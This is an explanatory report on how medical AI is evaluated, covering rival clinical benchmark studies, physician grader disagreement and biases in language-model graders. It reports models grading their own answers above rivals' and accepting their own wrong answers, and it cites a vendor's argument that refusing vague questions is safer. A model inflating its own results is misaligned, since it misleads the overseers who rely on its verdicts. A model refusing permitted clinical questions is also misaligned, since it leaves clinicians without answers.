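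Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, said the study had mistaken complete-sounding answers for clinically good ones. According to Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, the company also argued that refusing a risky or vague question may be the safer response. UpToDate refused 19% of the NYU queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, so its average score depends heavily on how refusals were scored. If every refusal had received the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers would have averaged about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall average. If refusals had received a 2, the others would have averaged 3.44, still below the general models.

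### The opposite result two weeks later

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, according to Palmer, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. In the resulting study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users, each in their own specialty. They judged accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness separately.

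OpenEvidence came first on all five. On accuracy, its average win difference was +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Many of these pairs were close. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the two about equal in the other 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrinks to 9.6 points.

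The researchers had no affiliation with OpenEvidence and analysed the votes without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the evaluation, so the voters may be unusually interested in such tools. About half had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the others, so familiarity may have helped it but doesn't explain most of its lead.

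The two studies reached different conclusions about which kind of system is better, and in each study the questions came from the kind that won. Doctors may take different problems to a hospital chatbot than to OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and those in the second study were far longer. His description of the second study seems doubtful, because the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print, such as a question about the size that separates a lung nodule from a mass, are all one sentence or less.

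The source of the questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, model graders scored GPT-5.2 at 88.0 and OpenEvidence at 62.6. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians voted on 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence had an accuracy lead of 14.1 points while GPT-5.5's was −8.0. The method of judging probably matters, though the model versions and question samples also differed.

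### Length, formatting and tone

Feng and colleagues split the votes by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter than its opponent's. The table shows the resulting win differences in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy, longer answer | Accuracy, shorter answer | Completeness, longer answer | Completeness, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
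| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |

A longer answer can understandably seem more complete, but extra text doesn't make it more accurate. Length's effect on accuracy results comes partly from the opponents. GPT-5.5 was the weakest system and wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so when another system's answer was longer, the opponent was often GPT-5.5. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's own accuracy result was 25 points better when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence kept a lead even when its answers were shorter, so length alone didn't decide the ranking.

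On MedArena, winning answers were also longer, but Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of length once they accounted for formatting. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, while lists made it somewhat less likely. Adjusting for style changed which model came first. It also cut Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 257 points to 161, which lowers its expected win rate against Claude from 81% to 72%. Wu and colleagues still conclude that style hardly affects the ranking, because the ratings with and without the adjustment correlate at 0.96.

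Such adjustments are hard to interpret because style and substance overlap. A longer answer may include a useful warning, and bold text may help a busy doctor find the dose. Voters gave a reason for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in only about a fifth. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation, a reasonable concern in a letter to a patient.

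Tone may have affected the NYU ratings as well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in that study, told Spichak that judging whole answers favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

Citations seem to sway voters too. Feng and colleagues hid them in the main part of their study, and OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 24.7 points. Among another group of physicians, who saw the citations, its lead was 35.7 points. The citations may have helped them check the claims, made the answers look more trustworthy, or revealed which company the answers came from. Even when the citations were hidden, OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, so physicians must have judged the sources from clues in the text, such as the name of a guideline, or from their general impression of the answer.

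### When both answers are bad

MedArena's "neither" button lets a clinician reject both answers. One voter used it for an image of brain tissue, after one model invented signs of a herpes infection and the other mistook the tissue for liver. A Bradley–Terry rating can't show that both answers were bad, because it depends only on the differences between models. If every model became more dangerous but voters' preferences among them stayed the same, the ratings wouldn't change.

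A win rate also treats all losses alike. A model that gives slightly better answers in 90 of 100 comparisons and recommends a lethal dose in the other 10 could have a win rate of 90%. It loses those 10 only if the voters notice the lethal dose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may prefer a wrong answer because it is persuasive.

Palmer describes NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how often models give dangerous answers to questions from real consultations sent to specialists. Four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The NYU physicians, by contrast, rated the general models higher overall and found no significant difference in safety. Most severe errors in NOHARM were missing recommendations, which a voter can easily overlook when both answers omit the same one.

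## How far clinicians agree when they grade

Votes, ratings and rubric verdicts rely on clinicians' ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers use doctors' verdicts as the standard because open medical questions have no answer key that a program could check against, and because doctors make these judgments in practice. But when two doctors reach opposite verdicts on the same answer, the score depends on which of them graded it.

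### The cost of clinician grading

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, write that many people consider blinded physician grading the gold standard. Such grading is slow and expensive, so most studies use a few physicians, often from one hospital or specialty. They combined seven of these studies into a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. Its answers came from 160 clinicians and nine models, but only 11 physicians gave all 9,217 scores.

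Rubrics add to the workload. For *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians each judged 23 sets of model replies to 250 cases, a tenth of the benchmark's cases, on up to 30 criteria per reply. At 20 seconds per verdict, each group's up to 172,500 verdicts would take up to about 960 hours.

Even with a large panel, each answer may have only one grader. The 149 physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues made 1,156 comparisons, fewer than two for each of the 620 questions. The four systems' answers to each question can be paired in six ways, so most of the pairs they compared probably had only one judge.

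How well physicians agree varies with the task. In GRAND-ROUNDS, they agreed on 95% of scores for decisions about a patient's care but only 67% of scores on a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning. These figures count close scores as agreement. The physicians' 92% agreement on diagnosis scores for difficult published cases likewise includes scores one point apart on a scale from 0 to 5, so it doesn't mean they gave identical scores 92% of the time.

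In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel re-scored 30 cases and agreed only weakly with the first panel, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.41. However, 30 cases are too few to measure this agreement precisely.

### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench, for which physicians judged whether model replies met some of the benchmark's criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

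Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would disagree on only 35% of cases by chance. Correcting the observed agreement for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in verdicts comes from. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted the model

$$\text{verdict} = \text{average} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{remainder}.$$

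| Source | Share of variance | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | The particular reply, each physician's reaction to it, and chance |

The 81.8% is a share of the variation in verdicts, not of the disagreement. Part of it exists because some replies are good and others bad, which physicians can agree on. Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the problem by treating the whole remainder as noise.

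A rough calculation separates the two parts. If two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance between physicians on the same case is half that, or about 0.11, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60% for physicians who react differently to the same reply. The other 22 points of the remainder are differences between replies that physicians agree on.

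The main conclusion still holds, because how strict a physician is in general accounts for only about 4% of the variation between physicians on the same case. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion they were grading also explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

### Strictness, case-by-case differences and inconsistency

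Borgohain and Mariathas borrow their terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise is a difference in how strict graders are overall. Pattern noise arises when equally strict graders react differently to particular cases, perhaps because one worries more about missed infections and the other about needless scans. Occasion noise is inconsistency within a single grader, such as a doctor who accepts a reply on Monday but would have rejected it on Friday.

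Level noise is small in HealthBench, but it can still distort a comparison between models. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians mark a criterion as met. If one physician grades all of model A's replies and another grades all of model B's, the difference in their strictness alone could easily create a 9-point gap between the models.

Clinicians' grades can differ more when the panel is small. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted information from messages and had two independent clinicians judge the same 50 replies to them. One gave credit for appropriate caution on 52% of the replies and the other on 70%.

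No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and gave the same diagnosis for only 53% of the borderline ones. Borderline biopsies are unusually hard to classify, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

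### Missing information and ambiguous wording

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately classified the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

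Physicians disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or wording was ambiguous (odds ratio about 2.5). True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, though it could have a small effect (95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25).

One plausible explanation is that physicians make different assumptions about missing details. If a parent reports a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may imagine a newborn who needs emergency care and another a healthy ten-year-old. When the medicine itself is uncertain, both may know this and agree that the reply should mention it.

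The comparison shows a correlation, although Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as a cleaner causal test than their earlier ones. Physicians may have judged different criteria in the three groups, and disagreement was highest (30.0%) in the part of HealthBench about seeking context. The categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

They suggest closing such information gaps in the test cases. This would probably make grading more consistent, but real patients often leave things out, and a test without gaps can't show whether a model asks for missing information. Telling graders how to treat missing facts might also make grading somewhat more consistent, without making the cases less realistic.

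The study's main limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, it's unclear whether one physician held an unusual view or the profession is evenly split. Having so few graders also weakens the finding that physicians disagree most about borderline replies, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who marked the criterion as met, and a tie therefore makes the reply borderline. A version that avoids most of this circularity explains only about 3% of the variation. The verdicts also cover only 34 widely used criteria, so physicians may agree more or less on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

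### Who does the grading

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagree more or less when grading within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, and the most common specialty made up only about 42% of a typical physician's cases, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The topic of the conversation didn't matter much either. Disagreement was 20.8% in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine, and 31.8% in vascular surgery, though the last figure comes from only 44 cases.

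*ClinConsensus* provides a rough test of whether experience affects grading. Residents, who are still in training, made up 80 of the 90 physicians in one group, while all 45 in the other were attending physicians or more senior. On 82,500 matched verdicts, the macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77, which implies a kappa of about 0.54. The two groups marked similar shares of criteria as met (51% and 54%), so seniority seems to have had little effect on strictness. The paper doesn't report agreement within each group, so we can't tell whether seniority caused any of the disagreement.

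The groups agreed least on replies from Kimi K2.5 (0.71) and most on those from DeepSeek V3.2 (0.84). *ClinConsensus* links low agreement to plausible replies that don't explicitly state emergency thresholds or limits on medication. The number of graders may also have affected agreement. The four models with the highest agreement each had more than 20 graders from the senior group, while the other seven had between 4 and 12, so a single unusual grader could have changed the results for those seven more.

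There is weaker evidence that where doctors work affects how they grade. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) compared physicians from different hospitals on 411 oncology criteria. Their macro-F1 scores, measured against their colleagues' combined verdicts, differed by up to 0.078. But the largest gap was between two individuals and may have had nothing to do with their hospitals. Country probably matters more than hospital, because drugs and guidelines differ between countries. A direct test would have doctors in several countries grade the same answers.

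Direct comparisons of lay and clinician graders are also scarce. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) used medical students to grade answers to patients' questions about hospital stays. The students first completed a calibration phase, and the researchers kept only those who met the study's criteria. The paper acknowledges that the students' judgments may still differ from those of practising clinicians. Patients can judge whether they understand an answer, but most can't tell whether a dose is right, so it makes sense to ask patients and clinicians different questions.

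### Which doctors to compare a model with

Clinicians also write the answers that serve as a human baseline. Buckley and colleagues ask whether these answers should come from average doctors or experts, and from generalists or specialists. The time and resources the doctors have also affect the baseline.

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 5,620 consultations on JD Health, a Chinese online health platform. The patient in each consultation uploaded at least one medical image. The platform limits the length of each message and expects doctors to reply within about 20 seconds. For 200 cases, the researchers also asked physicians to write new replies with ample time and access to reference materials.

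| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with time and references | 60.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.66 |
| Physicians' original online replies | 50.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.53 |

Claude matched the hurried doctors but scored more than 9 points below those who had time to think. The hurried replies are the right comparison for a platform that wants to know whether a model would improve its current service, but matching them doesn't show that a model performs as well as doctors can. Reference materials also raised doctors' scores in Microsoft's diagnostic study.

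Many of the MedRealMM researchers work for JD Health, and a model did the scoring. On a separate set of 200 cases, a physician panel gave Claude's replies 59.5%, while three model graders gave them between 49% and 53%. Physicians might therefore have given higher scores throughout the table, and the gaps between scores might also have been different. The researchers also generated the first draft of each rubric from the original online reply, which may have favoured that reply even after physicians revised the criteria.

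An average baseline also doesn't show how much doctors differ. Physicians' replies in *ClinConsensus* met about 10 of 30 criteria on average, but the middle half of replies met between 6 and 14. A model that meets 12 criteria would score above the average but below many of the doctors' replies.

### More graders, adjudication and the spread

Averaging several graders reduces the noise. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar graders has reliability

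$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Taking HealthBench's kappa of 0.37 as $r$, three graders reach 0.64, five reach 0.75, and it takes seven to reach 0.80.

The formula also helps interpret high published reliabilities. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had reliabilities between 0.748 and 0.940, which implies about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. The experts were less consistent when rating prescriptions from doctors (0.668) than those from models (0.903). The doctors' prescriptions may have been harder to judge, or they may only have differed less in quality, which lowers this kind of coefficient.

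When grading time is limited, grading more cases is often better for ranking models than having more physicians grade each case, because random disagreements average out over many cases. Differences in strictness don't average out if each physician grades only one model, so every physician should grade answers from all the models.

Adjudication brings in another clinician when the first graders disagree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used this method to grade five models' answers to 3,600 flashcard questions. Two physicians graded each answer, and 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority. A third physician's vote settled 91.6% of these. Because a third vote breaks any one-to-one tie unless the physician abstains, this figure isn't evidence that the third physician was right.

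These physicians voted independently. If graders discuss their disagreements instead, one can point out a sentence the other missed, but a senior colleague may also win the argument by rank alone.

On another 200 questions, ten physicians graded every answer and could see a reference answer as they did so. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, kappa rose to 0.71. A majority is easier to agree with than a single colleague because it cancels out some individual quirks. Studies that compare a model grader with a majority should therefore compare individual physicians with a majority too.

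Philipp and colleagues also let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. The median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Without this option, many of those abstentions would have been guesses.

A majority vote gives the same label whether graders split two to one or all agree. Suppose three physicians grade a reply about a painkiller, and only the kidney specialist notices that the dose is dangerous for this patient. The reply passes by two votes to one, and the specialist's objection is lost from the data. A model grader that also rejects the reply is then marked wrong, even though it agrees with the specialist.

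Panels with mixed expertise are more likely to include someone who notices such a problem. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had six physicians assess 110 cases, each from the standpoint of three specialties. The paper also cites work that compares a model with several expert opinions instead of one majority label. Benchmark developers could make such comparisons possible by publishing every verdict and reporting results separately for unanimous and split cases. For safety criteria, a single vote that a reply is dangerous should trigger another review.

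## Systematic errors of language models as graders

Averaging many physicians' verdicts cancels out much of their disagreement because they make different mistakes, whereas a model grader tends to repeat the same ones. If it favours long answers, it does so throughout the benchmark, and grading another 10,000 answers makes the score more precise without correcting the bias.

### What a model grader reads and returns

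A model grader's prompt contains the question, one or more answers, some instructions, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) prints several such prompts. In the simplest, the grader gets a conversation and one criterion, and returns "true" if the last reply meets every part of the criterion and "false" otherwise. In others, it checks the reply against a whole rubric at once, gives a single score, or picks the better of two replies. A program then turns these outputs into the benchmark score.

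Model graders appeal to researchers mainly because they cost less than physicians. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 model judgments, each a ranking of eight answers or conversations. A physician who spent ten minutes on each would need about 2,300 hours. A model grader also applies the same instructions to every answer without tiring, and researchers can rerun it on stored answers at any time.

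According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best-known evidence for model graders is still the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 85% of the time. But someone can prefer a reply without checking whether the dose in it is right. The MT-Bench study also found that graders were influenced by the order and length of answers and favoured their own answers.

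### Order of presentation

When a language model compares two answers, it often favors the one it reads first. The model reads both as one continuous text, so the first answer can affect how it reads the second, although it isn't clear why this usually helps the first.

The standard test for position bias is to swap the answers and ask again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four graders this way on 1,200 pairs each. When the graders had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120B reversed its verdict in 24% of pairs by choosing the same position both times. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, about the rate expected from random choice. A reversal does little harm if the two summaries are equally good, as many may have been, but a grader that can't declare a tie still reports one of them as better.

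Stronger graders seem to be less affected. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that using stronger graders reduces the effects of order and length but does not remove them. None of these three studies is about medicine, but there is no obvious reason medical answers would be exempt.

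Position bias is the easiest of these errors to correct. Researchers can grade each pair of answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Pombal and colleagues do. Ansari and colleagues had eight answers to compare, which can appear in 40,320 orders, too many to grade them all. They randomised the order instead and subtracted the average effect of each position. The problem doesn't arise if the grader sees only one answer at a time.

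### Length

Ansari and colleagues also measured how a grader's ranking of an answer changes with the answer's length, after accounting for which model wrote it and where it appeared. On physicians' questions, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in a list of eight. In simulated consultations, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

These figures are associations, and longer answers may deserve some of the advantage, since they may include a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that separates length from content. Long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions, which useful detail can't explain.

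Physicians also tend to favour longer answers, so models trained on human preferences may have learned to do the same. A length adjustment such as HealthBench Professional's corrects the final score but does not change the grader's verdicts.

### Self-preference in the Stanford study

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. The Stanford study by Ansari and colleagues deals with this by comparing how different graders rank the same answer.

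Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered the 620 questions from physicians on OpenEvidence that Feng and colleagues had used. Each model then graded all eight answers to every question, in random order and with the models' names hidden. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on the five criteria that Feng and colleagues' physicians had used, then ranked the answers without ties.

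The models also played the physician in 200 simulated encounters based on teaching cases, while Mistral Small, which wasn't among the eight, played the patient. The graders ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight messages. They made 4,960 judgments on the questions, 6,400 on the encounters and 2,400 in two further checks.

Let $r_1$ to $r_7$ be the ranks that the seven outside graders give an answer, and $r_{\text{own}}$ the rank from the model that wrote it. The model's self-preference on that question is the outside graders' average rank minus its own:

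$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_7}{7} - r_{\text{own}}.$$

For example, the outside graders might rank an answer 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 6th, for an average of 4, while the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The self-preference is then 4 − 2 = +2 places. An answer's quality doesn't raise this number by itself, because the outside graders also rank good answers highly.

The table shows the results for the 620 questions. The score difference is the model's score for its own answers minus the outside graders' average score for them.

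| Model | Average rank from all eight graders | Self-preference in places | Score difference (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
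| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval, 1.18 to 1.26). GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other graders ranked them at about 4.7. The two GPT models account for more than half of the total effect. This is worrying because OpenAI's models are the most common graders in healthcare studies.

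The last column alone would be misleading. The Qwen models placed their own answers higher than the other graders did, although they look unbiased because they seldom ranked them above a rival's. Claude Opus 5's self-preference was near its maximum, although 0.97 looks moderate. Outside graders already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so the most it could have scored was about 1.0.

The average also slightly overestimates how far each grader moves its own answer. A grader that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, which makes the other graders' rankings of their own answers look more generous by comparison. If all eight graders were equally biased, each would move its own answer up by about 1.07 places relative to an unbiased grader.

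Removing the five scoring criteria made little difference (+1.26 on a sample of 100 questions). Showing the graders who wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. Self-preference was smaller in the simulated encounters, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

Ansari and colleagues suggest that graders respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would have chosen. The physicians' blinded review isn't finished, so a grader may sometimes be right about its own answer and the other seven wrong.

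### Why another study found no self-preference

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test, so differences in taste can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark failed code as passing when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, after adjustment for each grader's general strictness. The two Llama 4 models showed no strong preference for themselves. The extra points were measured against the majority vote of five models, so they don't show how far the graders' judgments were from physicians'.

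Similarly, Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models accepted their own flashcard answers more often than graders from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Filling a gap in a flashcard leaves little room for a model to favor its own style. A simpler explanation is that the same factual error leads a model to give a wrong answer and then mark it as correct.

Buckley and colleagues, who developed the grading model PrecepTron, found no systematic self-preference in three other graders. They had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answer cases in four clinical tasks and score all the answers with each task's rubric.

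The most likely reason for the different result is that these graders scored answers instead of ranking them. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, self-preference was much stronger when a grader compared two answers than when it scored one or checked it against a rubric. Scores can also hide a preference. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than outside graders did, probably because it was strict with every model, yet it ranked its own answers above 94% of competing ones. Strictness also varied widely in the PrecepTron comparison, where the three graders' average scores differed by up to 17 percentage points on one task.

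The tasks and models may also have affected the results. The largest PrecepTron task allowed at most three diagnoses for a case with a known answer, and the smallest had only six cases. PrecepTron didn't include the GPT-5.6 models, and without them the Stanford average would be about 0.8 places. The two results are compatible if self-preference mainly affects rankings of open-ended answers. Researchers could check this by having the same graders score and rank the same answers, then adjusting the scores for each grader's strictness.

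### Leniency

A lenient grader gives credit that a clinician would not. In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues mention an examiner model that graded leniently until it was instructed to be stricter.

Stricter instructions don't necessarily make a grader better at telling good answers from bad ones. DeLucia and colleagues asked models to find HealthBench answers with important omissions. With a five-point scale, GPT-5 mini caught 68% of the incomplete answers. When the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions, it caught 84%, but it also flagged more of the complete ones. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, slipped from 0.66 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. (The standard in this test is itself shaky, because GPT-4.1 decided which answers were incomplete by checking them against physicians'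 criteria.)

Model graders aren't lenient on every task. Buckley and colleagues report that on difficult published cases, physicians gave an average of 88% of the available points, while the three leading model graders gave between 71% and 80%. Claude was the strictest of the three, but on emergency department cases it gave higher scores than the physicians. A correction based on one task may therefore make scores less accurate on another.

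### The missing-information study

Leniency matters most when readers treat a score as a measure of safety. In July 2026, Afrasyab tested whether models notice missing information. He deleted the second half of the last user message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A reply passed if it pointed out the gap, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a question. A confident answer counted as over-commitment.

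GPT-5.5 first graded all 200 replies, including its own. Models from all four providers then graded the same replies, which made it possible to score each model without the grader from its own provider.

| Model tested | Over-commitment, GPT-5.5 as the only grader | Over-commitment, graders from the other three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
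| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it graded itself and third when the others graded it. Part of the 16-point difference arises because GPT-5.5 graded all four models' replies more leniently than the other graders did, but about 10 points remain after adjusting for that. With only 50 conversations, this remainder isn't statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, the same-provider effect has a p-value of 0.04 (1/24), the lowest the test could produce, because it compares only 24 ways of matching graders to models.

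How lenient the model graders appeared also depended on which clinician they were compared with. On the sample of 50 replies, the two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%, while the four model graders passed between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians may simply have different policies, since one doctor might insist on asking questions first while another gives provisional advice and explains its limits.

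Some of the test messages were also poor examples of missing information. Of the 33 different messages used in this sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative work. In one conversation, a question about cocaine was cut short. Gemini noted this, guessed the rest of the question and answered no. This counted as over-commitment, though many clinicians would probably accept the reply.

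The study gives different amounts of support to three possible remedies:

- **Excluding graders from the same provider.** The data support this most clearly when there is only one grader. When all four graded together, leaving out any one of them didn't change the ranking, so a mixed panel also protected the order of the models. Excluding the provider's own grader didn't make the verdicts as strict as the stricter clinician's.
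- **Requiring unanimity.** If a reply passed only when all four graders accepted it, kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.56, compared with 0.30 when two votes were enough. The number of replies passed against that clinician's judgment fell from 16 to 8. But Grok alone did about as well (0.55), and unanimity hardly improved agreement with the more lenient clinician (0.38 against 0.35). The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four graders had passed. Afrasyab compared eight rules on 50 replies, so this is a hypothesis to test on a larger sample.
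- **Swapping the order of answers.** The study provides no evidence on this, because the graders judged one reply at a time. It did shuffle the options in exam questions, but that tested the models as exam takers. The case for swapping comes from studies of paired comparisons.

Asking one grader repeatedly is unlikely to replace a mixed panel. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated.

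### Fluent errors and missing knowledge

A language model grader can catch a wrong dose only if the right dose is in the prompt or the model learned it in training. Otherwise it has to judge by how the answer reads, and a wrong number doesn't make a sentence less fluent. Li and colleagues point out that a GPT grader may have the same gaps in knowledge that led a GPT model to write the wrong answer.

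Farrow and colleagues tested how much graders depend on facts in the prompt by removing the criteria that required checking specific medical facts from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs of correct and false answers, the grader scored the correct answer higher 79% of the time with the full rubrics and 66% without those criteria, counting ties as half. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, so without those facts the grader often gave a true answer and a false one the same score.

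Model graders also rarely abstain from judging an answer. Physicians in the German flashcard study abstained more often on harder questions, but Philipp and colleagues report that seven of nine model graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash, the grader that agreed best with physicians, never abstained.

A grader can reach the correct verdict without noticing the right problem. DeLucia and colleagues found that when the graders they tested and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader wanted one about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A developer who used the grader's explanation to improve the model would have fixed a different problem from the one the clinician found.

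Errors are easier to catch when the record shows what was done. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks, such as a skipped laboratory check. A majority vote of model graders caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based program caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

### Weak, outdated and retired graders

Benchmarks tend to keep the same grader so that scores stay comparable, but the models they test keep improving. OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench in 2025, and researchers now use the benchmark to test much stronger models. An older grader may not know about a new guideline or study.

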